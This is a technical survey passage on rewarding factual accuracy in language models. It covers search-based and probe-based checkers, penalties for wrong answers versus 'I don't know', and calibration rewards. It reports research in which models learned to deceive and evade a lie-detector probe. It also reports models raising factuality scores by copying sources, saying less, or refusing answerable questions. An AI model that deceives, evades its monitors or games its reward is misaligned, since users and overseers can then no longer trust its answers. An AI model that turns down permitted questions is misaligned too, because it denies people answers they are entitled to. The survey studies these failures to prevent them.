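| The reward model's memory | Compare the claim with what the model learned in training | The model learned the same wrong figure, or an old one |
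| A supplied document | Find the passage about exports and compare the figures | The document is wrong or doesn't mention exports |
| Web search | Write a query, open the results, pick passages and compare | The results are irrelevant, outdated or contradictory |
| A database | Identify the country, years and measure, then read the records | The program picks the wrong record |
| A calculator or code | Extract the two totals and apply the formula | The totals or the formula are wrong |
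| Signals inside the answering model | Read the network's internal state as it writes "12%" | The model has learned the error as a fact |

If a document doesn't mention a claim, the checker should mark the claim as unsupported, not contradicted. *LLMpedia* (2026) warns that a judge without an explicit rule about this counts too many claims as false.

Web search covers far more facts than a supplied document, but the bad results have to be filtered out. In *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GPT-5 filtered queries and search results without seeing the correct answers. The same answering model then became consistently more accurate, so some of its earlier errors must have come from poor evidence.

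A database is the best way to check facts that a particular person or business is clearly responsible for. For *RecRM-Bench*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 9,391 answers from the recommendation system of Meituan, a Chinese platform for local services. About a third contained an invented shop or product, or a detail that conflicted with the merchant's real information. A program could catch many of these errors by looking up the merchant, if it found the right branch and the record was up to date.

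### Reward models that search

Reward models have used tools since at least 2023, when Lei Li and colleagues published *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*. That work covered simple checks, such as looking up a date in a calendar, and its answers averaged only 49 tokens.

*OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to answers of nearly 600 tokens. Its reward model reads a question and two answers, chooses a search tool, reads the results and searches again if necessary. It then picks the better answer and gives a short explanation. It can search Wikipedia, scientific papers on arXiv and medical papers on PubMed.

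To make the training data, the researchers had a language model write a question about a document, then answer it once with the document and once without. They labelled the answer written with the document as better. This produced over 27,000 pairs without human labellers. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that training an answering model on similar pairs made it less accurate, but here the pairs train only the judge.

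Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The reward for each verdict was

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[R_{\text{verdict}} > 0]\,R_{\text{tool}},$$

where $R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 for choosing a suitable tool. With λ = 0.5, a correct verdict earns 1.5 with the right tool and 1 without it, while a wrong verdict earns nothing. When the researchers removed the tool reward, the model stopped searching and guessed. When they paid it for using tools even if its verdict was wrong, it searched too much.

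The tool reward doesn't show that a verdict depends on the evidence. *Rufus-Air* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions by searching the web, has the same problem. It requires at least two successful tool calls before an answer can earn a positive reward, but the model can still run two searches and then answer from memory.

On new questions of the same three kinds, the results were:

| Judge | Without tools | With tools |
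|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 58.3% | 63.2% |
| RM-R1, trained on the same pairs | 68.0% | Not tested |
| OpenReward | Not tested | 91.3% |

Training and search together evidently helped a lot on this test, but the labels record which answer came from a model that had the document, not which answer is true. DeepSeek-V3.1 agreed with only 33% of the medical labels, well below the 50% expected by chance. It may have judged badly, or the answers written without the document may often have been better. OpenReward could also have learned to recognise the style of answers written with a document.

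On two established tests with different kinds of pairs, OpenReward averaged 78.5%, almost the same as the 78.1% of a reward model without search that was trained on 420,000 examples. Its effect on answering models was also modest. Training Qwen2.5-7B with DPO on pairs selected by OpenReward raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA from 39.0% to 43.3%, but left its score on TriviaQA, a trivia test, at about 50%. Pairs selected by RM-R1, which doesn't search, raised the TriviaQA score to 51.5%.

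OpenReward uses a Wikipedia index from 2018, so it can't confirm later facts and may reject a correct new figure. Chen and colleagues' yes-or-no reward has a similar limit, because it uses web pages saved before training. By contrast, *STAMP* (2026), a method for training search agents on the live web, checks whether the pages cited in an answer support the people, places and things the answer names. This catches citations to real pages that don't support the claims attached to them.

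### A list of required facts

A developer can also do the searching before training. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*, collect the facts that a good answer to each question should contain. Their method works as follows:

1. A program searches for passages about the question, rewrites the query using what it finds, and repeats until it finds nothing new.
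2. A language model discards passages from the wrong period, such as an article from before the iPhone 17's release in reply to a question about its camera.
3. The model extracts facts from the passages, merges duplicates and marks each fact as vital or merely useful.
4. A smaller model, Search-Gen-V, checks whether each paragraph of an answer states each fact fully, partly or not at all.
5. A program keeps the best result for each fact and computes a weighted average.

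For the exports question, the size of the fall might be vital, with a weight of 1, and its cause useful, with a weight of 0.5. An answer that states the size fully and the cause partly would score (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.83.

Search-Gen-V is a version of Qwen3-4B that was first trained to imitate a much larger model's verdicts on answers to about 3,200 questions. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it mainly for agreeing with those verdicts, and partly for using the right format. On 84 new questions, its F1 score for agreement with the larger model's verdicts rose from 0.58 to 0.72, close to the 0.74 of a model with 235 billion parameters. On long research reports, it scored 0.57, up from 0.42 before training, while the 235-billion-parameter model scored 0.61.

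For short answers, a simple program that looks for an exact match with the reference answer scored higher (0.82) than Search-Gen-V (0.77). The score rose to 0.94 when the program accepted exact matches and Search-Gen-V checked the rest. This combination catches correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, without running a language model on easy cases.

The method is better at finding missing facts than false ones. An answer that contains every required fact gets full marks even if it adds ten invented ones. Because the program keeps the best result for each fact, an answer that gives the size of the fall as 12% in one paragraph and 21% in another still gets full credit for it. A reward for factual accuracy would need a separate check for false claims.

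Preparing the list is also slow, at one to two hours per question. The 3,000 questions that needed the full process would take four to eight months if they were done one at a time, although computers can work on many at once. The researchers hadn't yet used Search-Gen-V to train an answering model.

### Tying a figure to a record

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a stricter check for numbers. Figures in an answer carry hidden tags that link them to data records. Each record gives the measure, the country or other subject, the date, the value and the unit. Before the user sees the answer, a program compares each tagged figure with its record, marking it as verified if they match and flagging it if they don't. The program shows a figure without a tag as unverified, even if it is correct.

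The publisher of the data can choose how closely the figures must match. A drug dose might have to be exact, while a figure for economic growth might only need to be correct to one decimal place. The program can also recognise "5K" as 5,000, or allow a wider range for figures described as "about" or "roughly".

One of the rounding rules is too generous because it rounds both the stated figure and the true value before comparing them. The Philippine economy grew by 5.7% in 2024, so with rounding to whole numbers, the program accepts "6%". It also accepts "6.4%", because 6.4 rounds to 6. The rule described earlier, which compares the difference with half the step of the stated figure's last digit, accepts "6%" but rejects "6.4%".

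The program guarantees that every verified figure has a matching record under the chosen rule, and the answering model can't fake the mark by writing a tick. But the program compares only the number, so the surrounding words can still be wrong. For example, "Philippine exports grew by 5.7%" could pass if the figure's tag points to a record for economic growth. PCN is a method for displaying answers, but a developer could use the same comparison in a reward, along with a check of the words.

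### A percentage, checked step by step

A percentage that the model calculated may not be in any record, so a checker has to work it out. For "Exports fell by 12% last year", it can proceed as follows:

1. Identify the country, the measure, the two years, and how precisely the answer states the figure.
2. Find both totals, $50 billion and $44 billion, and make sure they use the same currency and definition.
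3. Recompute the change: (44 − 50) ÷ 50 × 100 = −12%.
4. Compare the results. A whole-number percentage can differ by up to 0.5 percentage points, so 12% passes, while 14% and 21% fail.

Correct arithmetic can still produce a false answer. Suppose the statistics office has since revised the second total to $46 billion, but the database still has the old one. The true fall is now 8%:

| Answer | Is the arithmetic right? | Do the totals match the database? | Is the answer true? |
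|---|---|---|---|
| From $50 billion to $44 billion, or 12% | Yes | Yes | No |
| From $50 billion to $44 billion, or 14% | No | Yes | No |
| From $60 billion to $44 billion, or 27% | Yes | No | No |
| From $50 billion to $46 billion, or 8% | Yes | No | Yes |

A calculator alone would accept three of these answers. Also checking the totals would leave only the first, which is false, and training on that result would teach the answering model the outdated figure. PCN has the same limit, since it guarantees that a number matches the data but not that the data are true. Developers can reduce the risk by checking for revisions before every round of training.

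### Signals inside the answering model

A language model's internal state may contain information about an error that its answer doesn't show. To look for it, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read the model's activations, which are the numbers passed between its layers. Orgad and colleagues tested probes on four small models and ten sets of questions. The probes worked best when they read the activations at the words that gave the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

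On TriviaQA, the probe for one version of Mistral-7B scored 0.85 at telling right answers from wrong ones, where guessing scores 0.5. The best method based on the model's output probabilities scored 0.75, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74.

Some of this signal probably reflects the question's difficulty, because a probe applied to the model's state before it started answering already scored 0.76. But difficulty can't explain all of it. When Orgad and colleagues used the probe to choose among 30 answers to the same question, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions, including ones the model usually got wrong. The model's internal state can therefore contain information that favours the correct answer even when the model usually gives a wrong one.

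Probes transfer badly between tasks. A probe trained on one task rarely beat the output-probability method on another, unless the two tasks needed similar skills. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports nearly random results outside the training data, even on similar questions. A developer can't assume that a probe trained on biographies will catch wrong percentages.

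In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes as a reward to teach Gemma 3 12B to correct its own mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro first checked the claims in Gemma's answers with web search, and the researchers trained probes on a frozen copy of Gemma to predict the verdicts. When a probe flagged a claim, the model being trained had to keep, withdraw or correct it. Other probes scored its response, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely.

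The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but retraining the model accounted for only 10 percentage points of this. Another 13 came from fixing or withdrawing flagged claims, and 35 came from inserting the corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Developers would get those 35 points only by keeping the probes running whenever someone uses the model. The retrained model made about as many claims as before, so it didn't reduce hallucinations simply by writing less. Gemini supplied the training labels and graded the results, which may have made the improvement look larger.

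Other systems use signals from inside a model. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) bases part of its reward on how strongly attention heads activate. These are the parts of a network that pass information between words. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reads the internal state of a second model as it processes the answer, so the method doesn't need access to the model that wrote the answer.

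### Cost and evasion

The main advantage of probes is that they are cheap. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimated that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. *Rufus-Air* instead saves money by using a cheaper search service in training than in testing.

Prasad and colleagues suggest checking claims with a probe first and sending only the uncertain ones to a more expensive checker, such as a search. If the probe costs a ninetieth as much as a search and sends 10% of claims on to be searched, the total cost is about a ninth of searching for every claim. But the search won't catch errors that the probe confidently accepts.

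Using a probe as a reward can also reward the answering model for evading it, since the model could change its internal state so that the probe no longer recognises errors. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which uses a probe to reward a model for writing useful training problems, prevents this by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, so that the score depends only on the text. Prasad and colleagues did the same and found no sign of evasion, although they warn that longer training might produce it.

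Freezing the copy doesn't stop the model from finding false statements that the probe misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this risk with a probe that detected lies about information in the prompt. They used it to label training data, giving a lie +2 if the probe missed it and −1 if the probe caught it, while a truthful answer got +1. If the probe catches a share *p* of lies, lying earns on average

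$$2(1-p) - p = 2 - 3p,$$

which is less than 1 once the probe catches more than a third of lies. Lying at random then doesn't pay, but a model can still do better than honesty by learning which lies the probe misses.

In some runs with GRPO, over 85% of the trained model's answers were deceptive, and the model had learned to evade the probe. Training produced an honest model when the probe detected enough lies or when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was high enough. With DPO, which doesn't generate new answers during training, fewer than 25% of answers were deceptive at realistic detection rates.

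The experiment deliberately rewarded undetected lies more than the truth. Developers don't normally do that, but labellers who prefer confident answers can create a similar incentive by accident. Developers can look for evasion by checking a random sample of answers with a search tool that plays no part in training. If the share of false claims rises among those the probe accepts, the model is probably learning to evade the probe.

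## How heavily to penalise a wrong answer compared with "I don't know"

A checker can mark an answer as right or wrong, but a developer still has to decide how heavily to penalise a wrong answer compared with "I don't know". That choice determines how sure the answering model has to be for answering to earn more reward, on average, than abstaining. If errors are penalised no more than abstentions, the model does best by guessing every time, while a very large penalty makes it best to abstain on almost every question.

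### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the habit of guessing to the way developers train and test models:

1. Some facts follow no pattern and appear once or never in the training text.
2. A model that learns to predict text will therefore state false versions of some of them.
3. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most benchmarks give no points for abstaining.
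4. Developers choose models and training methods by their benchmark scores.
5. Models therefore keep guessing when they are unsure.

Birthdays are the standard example of a fact without a pattern. A model can learn spelling from its regularities, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. The researchers use Alan Turing's estimate that the chance of the next item being new is roughly the share of items in a sample that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the text probably lacks about 20% of the birthdays that could come up, and a guess at one of those has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

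Let *s* be the share of facts that appear once, *E* the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday) and *N* the number of training examples. With at least 99% probability, the model's error rate is at least

$$s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text. If *s* is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed error rate is about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors but has a large δ. The result therefore applies to models fresh from learning to predict text, and doesn't make hallucination inevitable.

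When a benchmark measures only accuracy, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Guessing 3,650 unknown birthdays would gain about 10 points and produce about 3,640 false dates. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" below an answer that contains hallucinations.

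They propose changing the main benchmarks instead of adding special tests for hallucination. Each question would include the penalty for an error, so that a model could decide whether to guess, as students do in exams with negative marking. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Four leading models answered each question twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of one point per error, the same method raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to 0.55.

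### Objections

Rare facts explain only some hallucinations. Books and articles usually appear many times in training text, yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

The fourth premise has the least direct evidence. The experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage developers from adopting a useful fix, but not that any developer has rejected one for that reason. Changing the benchmarks might not be enough either. In Hosking and colleagues' study, refusing to answer lowered people's overall ratings more than any other fault. A reward model trained on such ratings would encourage guessing even if every benchmark penalised wrong guesses.

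The researchers concede that stating the penalty is also unrealistic, because users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be. And a penalty works only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right. When the questions stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the fix, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

The point about incentives still applies to any score that treats errors and abstentions alike. Developers can correct the scores they use in their own training without waiting for benchmarks to change.

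### The abstention threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L*. A model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average by answering. This is more than 0 only if

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The threshold *t* is how sure the model has to be before answering pays:

| Threshold | Penalty for an error |
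|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

The 2025 version of the paper misprints the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, which would set the threshold at two-thirds. The 2026 version corrects it to 3.

The right confidence threshold for answering depends on how much harm an error could do. A made-up meaning for an acronym is usually harmless, but a wrong capacity limit for a lift could lead to an injury. A developer might choose a threshold of 50% for trivia and 99% for drug doses.

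Many rewards don't give 0 for an abstention. If a right answer earns *R*, an abstention *A* and a wrong answer *W*, the same reasoning gives

$$t = \frac{A - W}{R - W}.$$

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The confidence threshold for answering is therefore (1 + 1) ÷ (2 + 1), or two-thirds. The reward also includes a point for correct formatting, which doesn't affect the threshold because answers and abstentions can both earn it. Another term rewards the share of facts in the reasoning that a knowledge base supports. It changes the threshold only if it differs between answers and abstentions.

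On 300 SimpleQA questions, this training cut a 7-billion-parameter model's error rate from 78.0% to 57.7% and raised its abstention rate from 20.3% to 40.7%. The model answered five questions correctly before training and five after. A model that answers so few questions correctly would get the most reward by always abstaining. When Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce KnowRL, the model ended up refusing almost every question in some runs.

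Chen and colleagues' yes-or-no reward gives "I don't know" the same score as a correct answer, so the formula puts the threshold for answering at 100%. Answering can therefore never score higher than abstaining, and only the penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the model answering.

Mistakes by the checker limit how large the penalty can be. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error loses 9, but the checker wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers. A model that is always right then earns an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as if it had abstained. Developers should measure how often the checker rejects correct answers before they raise the penalty, especially for numbers, where a difference in format can look like an error.

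### How small a penalty changes the ranking

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, has slightly higher accuracy but makes almost three times as many errors. The scores below are points per 100 questions:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
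| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 0.05 | 20.7 | 20.3 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

The two models tie when 22 − 26*L* = 24 − 75*L*, which gives a penalty of *L* = 2 ÷ 49, or about 0.04. Any larger penalty puts the newer model ahead. Out of every 100 questions, the older model answered 51 more than the newer one, but got only two more right and 49 more wrong. Only about 4% of its extra answers were right, so they are worth giving only if answers that unreliable are useful to someone.

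Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison for the 2026 paper. The newer model got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The two tie at a penalty of about 0.08, which is still tiny. With a penalty of 1, always abstaining would outscore both models in either comparison.

### Setting the threshold in a reward model

A reward model trained on preference pairs learns to rank responses, but how confident a model should be before it answers depends on how far apart the rewards are for a correct answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking is compatible with a confidence threshold of 10% or 90%.

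Suppose a reward model gives 1.2 to a correct export figure, 0.9 to "I don't know" and 0 to a wrong figure. Guessing then has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the answering model's chance of being right is above 0.9 ÷ 1.2, or 75%. If the reward model instead gives 0.9 to the wrong figure and 0.5 to "I don't know", guessing scores higher however unsure the answering model is. This can easily happen if labellers dislike refusals.

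Developers can check the threshold by scoring correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions on a set of test questions, then computing it from the average scores. If it is too low, they can add pairs that prefer an abstention to a wrong answer, or subtract a term from the reward margin in such pairs. They also need pairs that prefer a correct answer to an abstention, or the reward model may learn to favour every refusal.

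### Three-way rewards

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, use the simplest version: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, which sets the threshold at 50%. They compared it with a two-way reward that gives −1 to both errors and abstentions. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of factual questions, were:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
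|---|---|---|---|
| None, from memory | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Two-way reward, from memory | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way reward, from memory | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| None, with retrieved documents | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Two-way reward, with retrieved documents | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward, with retrieved documents | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Without documents, the three-way reward turned errors into abstentions and left the number of right answers almost unchanged. With documents, it also increased the number of right answers. The two-way reward gave higher accuracy in both settings but also many more errors.

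The researchers also sampled 256 answers to each training question, relabelled the questions the model never got right with "I don't know", and trained the model to copy the labels. From memory, this model got 19.9% right and 33.5% wrong, which is worse on both counts than the model trained with the three-way reward.

Wei and colleagues trained with GRPO. If an abstention earns 0, GRPO makes abstaining more likely whenever the average reward in a group of answers is below 0. This happens when the share of right answers among the attempts is below the threshold. For example, with a penalty of 1, three right answers, four wrong ones and one abstention have an average reward of −1/8, so abstaining becomes slightly more likely.

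In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, the size of the penalty makes no difference, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. With three wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention gets an advantage of 1.73 whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.1 or 9. *KARL* (2026) reports that such groups have the most influence on how models learn to abstain, so any reward that ranks abstentions above wrong answers keeps pushing the model towards "I don't know". Once every answer in a group is an abstention, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing more from that question. *KARL* therefore lets the model explore what it can answer before teaching it when to abstain.

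### Rewards for stated confidence

A three-way reward builds one threshold into the model. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead train a model to give an answer and say how likely it is to be right. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If the true probability of being right is *p*, the average reward is

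$$p(1 - (1-q)^2) - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The second term is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. That reward is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. A model that is 60% sure that exports fell by 12% gets an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence and 0.2 if it states 100%.

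Some other measures of confidence would encourage deliberate errors. Suppose the reward subtracted the logarithmic score, which grows without limit as the stated confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn more, at 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of those paragraphs so that the model would sometimes lack the evidence it needed. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between that confidence and the share of correct answers. The average gap was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 after RLCR, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%).

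On six other sets of questions, RLCR reduced the gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 0.46 to 0.21. A developer who wanted a 75% threshold on a new topic would still need to check the model's stated confidence against its accuracy on that topic first.

A well-calibrated model can still make many errors. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and some users ignore warnings. Developers can deal with this by withholding answers whose stated confidence is below a threshold. They can set the threshold high for medicine and low for trivia without retraining the model.

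### Ranges, rounding and "roughly"

A model that is unsure of a figure or date can partially abstain, giving up some precision for a better chance of being right. For example, it can say that exports fell by "10% to 14%" or "roughly 12%", or that someone was born "sometime in autumn".

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) already score rounding this way in *AA-Omniscience*. They ask for the heat content of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct figure is 24.8, and the grader marks "25" as partly correct. The main score gives nothing for partly correct answers, so "25" earns the same as "I don't know". That is harsh for a figure less than 1% off, although they did ask for a decimal.

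A reward could give partial credit based on a range's width. Let *w* be the width of the stated range and *W* the width at which a range becomes useless to the user. A range that contains the true value scores 1 − *w*/*W*, or 0 if it is wider than *W*, and a range that misses it scores −*L*. Under the precision rule described earlier, a plain "12%" covers 11.5% to 12.5%, so its width is 1 percentage point.

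Suppose *W* is 8 percentage points, and the model is 60% sure of "12%" and 90% sure of "10% to 14%":

| Answer | Reward if right | Average with no penalty | Average with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.875 | 0.53 | −0.68 |
| 10% to 14% | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 8% to 16% | 0 | 0 | 0, if certain |
| I don't know | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the model should give the exact figure. With a penalty of 3, it should give the narrower range, which is more useful to the user than "I don't know". If the model assigned a probability of 1 to the figure being 12%, the exact answer would score highest with or without the penalty.

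Words such as "roughly" need a fixed meaning, or the model could add them to every figure without penalty. A developer might decide that "roughly 12%" covers 11% to 13% and earns 0.75 if right, less than the exact figure but more than the wider range. As with rounding, the useful width depends on what the user needs the figure for.

A fixed penalty is the same for "20% to 22%" as for "80% to 82%" when the true figure is 12%. The interval score, an alternative from statistics, penalises a range for both its width and how far it misses the true value. For a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, each percentage point of width adds 1 to the penalty and each point by which the range misses adds 20. The penalty is then 4 for "10% to 14%", 2 + 20 × 8 = 162 for "20% to 22%", and 1,362 for "80% to 82%". A few extreme misses could dominate training, so developers would probably need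 to cap the penalty.

### What released models do

*AA-Omniscience* began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory and are told to abstain unless they are confident. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty is 1 and the threshold is 50%. In 2025, only three of 36 models scored above 0, so a model that always abstained would have come fourth.

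The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly correct} + \text{abstained}},$$

so it leaves out the right answers. It shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not how often its answers are wrong. Two models that each get 10 questions out of 100 wrong can have very different rates. If one gets 80 right and abstains on 10, its rate is 50%. If the other gets 20 right and abstains on 70, its rate is 12.5%.

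Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an update from October 2026, removes questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, so it got about 12% of the questions wrong. That implies a hallucination rate of about 57%. The last column below is calculated from the published figures:

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
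|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 81% | About 49% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 64% | About 39% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 26% | About 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 79% | About 57% | About 12% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has about twice the hallucination rate of Claude 4.5 Haiku but gives wrong answers about half as often, on a harder set of questions. The rise in the best score from 4.8 in 2025 to 67 in 2026 is therefore real progress. With a penalty of 9, the leading model would still score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 if it answered the same questions.

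Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 share the lowest hallucination rate in the update, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. In an earlier edition, Artificial Analysis listed another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. Even a model that knows very little can reach such a rate by declining to answer nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to.

### Too many abstentions

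A model can abstain more often without being less accurate. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each correctly described 38.8% of the people and things they were asked about, but Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of cases and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama abstained much more often. But GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer about half the questions, and GPT-oss-20B declined 56%. *KGHaluBench* recommends that models at least tell users where to find reliable information when they abstain.

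Some models abstain because they are generally reluctant to answer, not because they recognise what they don't know. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that don't exist. Llama 3.1 8B made something up 7.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for Gemma 3. But models that often abstained on invented concepts also tended to abstain on real ones. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test made only of unanswerable questions, so developers also need to include questions the model can answer.

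Developers can also ask the model to guess on the questions it declined. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to answer every SimpleQA question, its share of right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so most of its abstentions were justified at any threshold above 9%. If half the extra answers had been right, a developer aiming for a threshold of 25% would have good reason to lower the penalty.

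## How models raise a factuality score without becoming more accurate

A model that declines every question makes no factual errors, so it would get a perfect score if only errors counted. Raising a score without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. This doesn't require intent, because training will produce more short, evasive or padded answers if they score higher than accurate ones.

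Factual rewards are easy to hack because a program can only count claims and look for evidence, which doesn't measure accuracy directly. A model can change those counts without correcting any errors.

### Saying less

The economy answer with 20 claims, one of them false, has a factual precision of 0.95, while an answer that gives only the country's capital scores 1. *Core* (2024) points out that even a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times has perfect precision, and proposes counting only claims that are informative and not repeated.

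When a model answers from supplied documents, it can also copy them. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from retrieved passages, with the share of supported sentences as the reward. Before training, the sentences the model wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied, so copying was an easy way to raise the score. The last column shows how many of the expected short answers appeared in the text:

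| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Declined | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward only | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the starting model | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The reward rose in all three runs, but the answers became less useful. Each penalty stopped one trick but encouraged another. With the penalty for copying, the model declined to answer most questions, and many of its sentences only restated the question. Asked about a song, for example, it wrote "The song was released".

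Changing what earns the reward worked better. Pham and colleagues' own method rewards a sentence only if the model didn't copy it, it adds information beyond the question, and the passages support it. Across four models and five sets of questions, the error rate of the sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38% at the median, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Both figures come from checkers that weren't used in training. Two language models that judged whole answers rated the trained models' answers about the same as the starting models' answers.

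### Refusing

A lower error rate can hide a loss of correct answers. *KnowRL* describes a test in which Skywork-OR1, a 7-billion-parameter model, learned from preference pairs whose chosen answers had high factual precision. Its error rate on SimpleQA fell from 76.3% to 43.3%, but its correct answers fell from seven out of 300 to one. The error rate fell mainly because the model declined to answer questions it had previously got wrong.

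Declining a question the model would probably get wrong is not reward hacking, but training may also make it decline questions it can answer. *KARL* tested the three-way reward of 1, 0 and −1 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 11.5% and its right answers only from 38.7% to 34.9%, which many developers would accept. Qwen2.5-7B declined 83.0% of the questions, and its right answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. *KARL*'s own reward gives credit for declining a question only if every other attempt at it also failed. With this reward, Llama got 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong.

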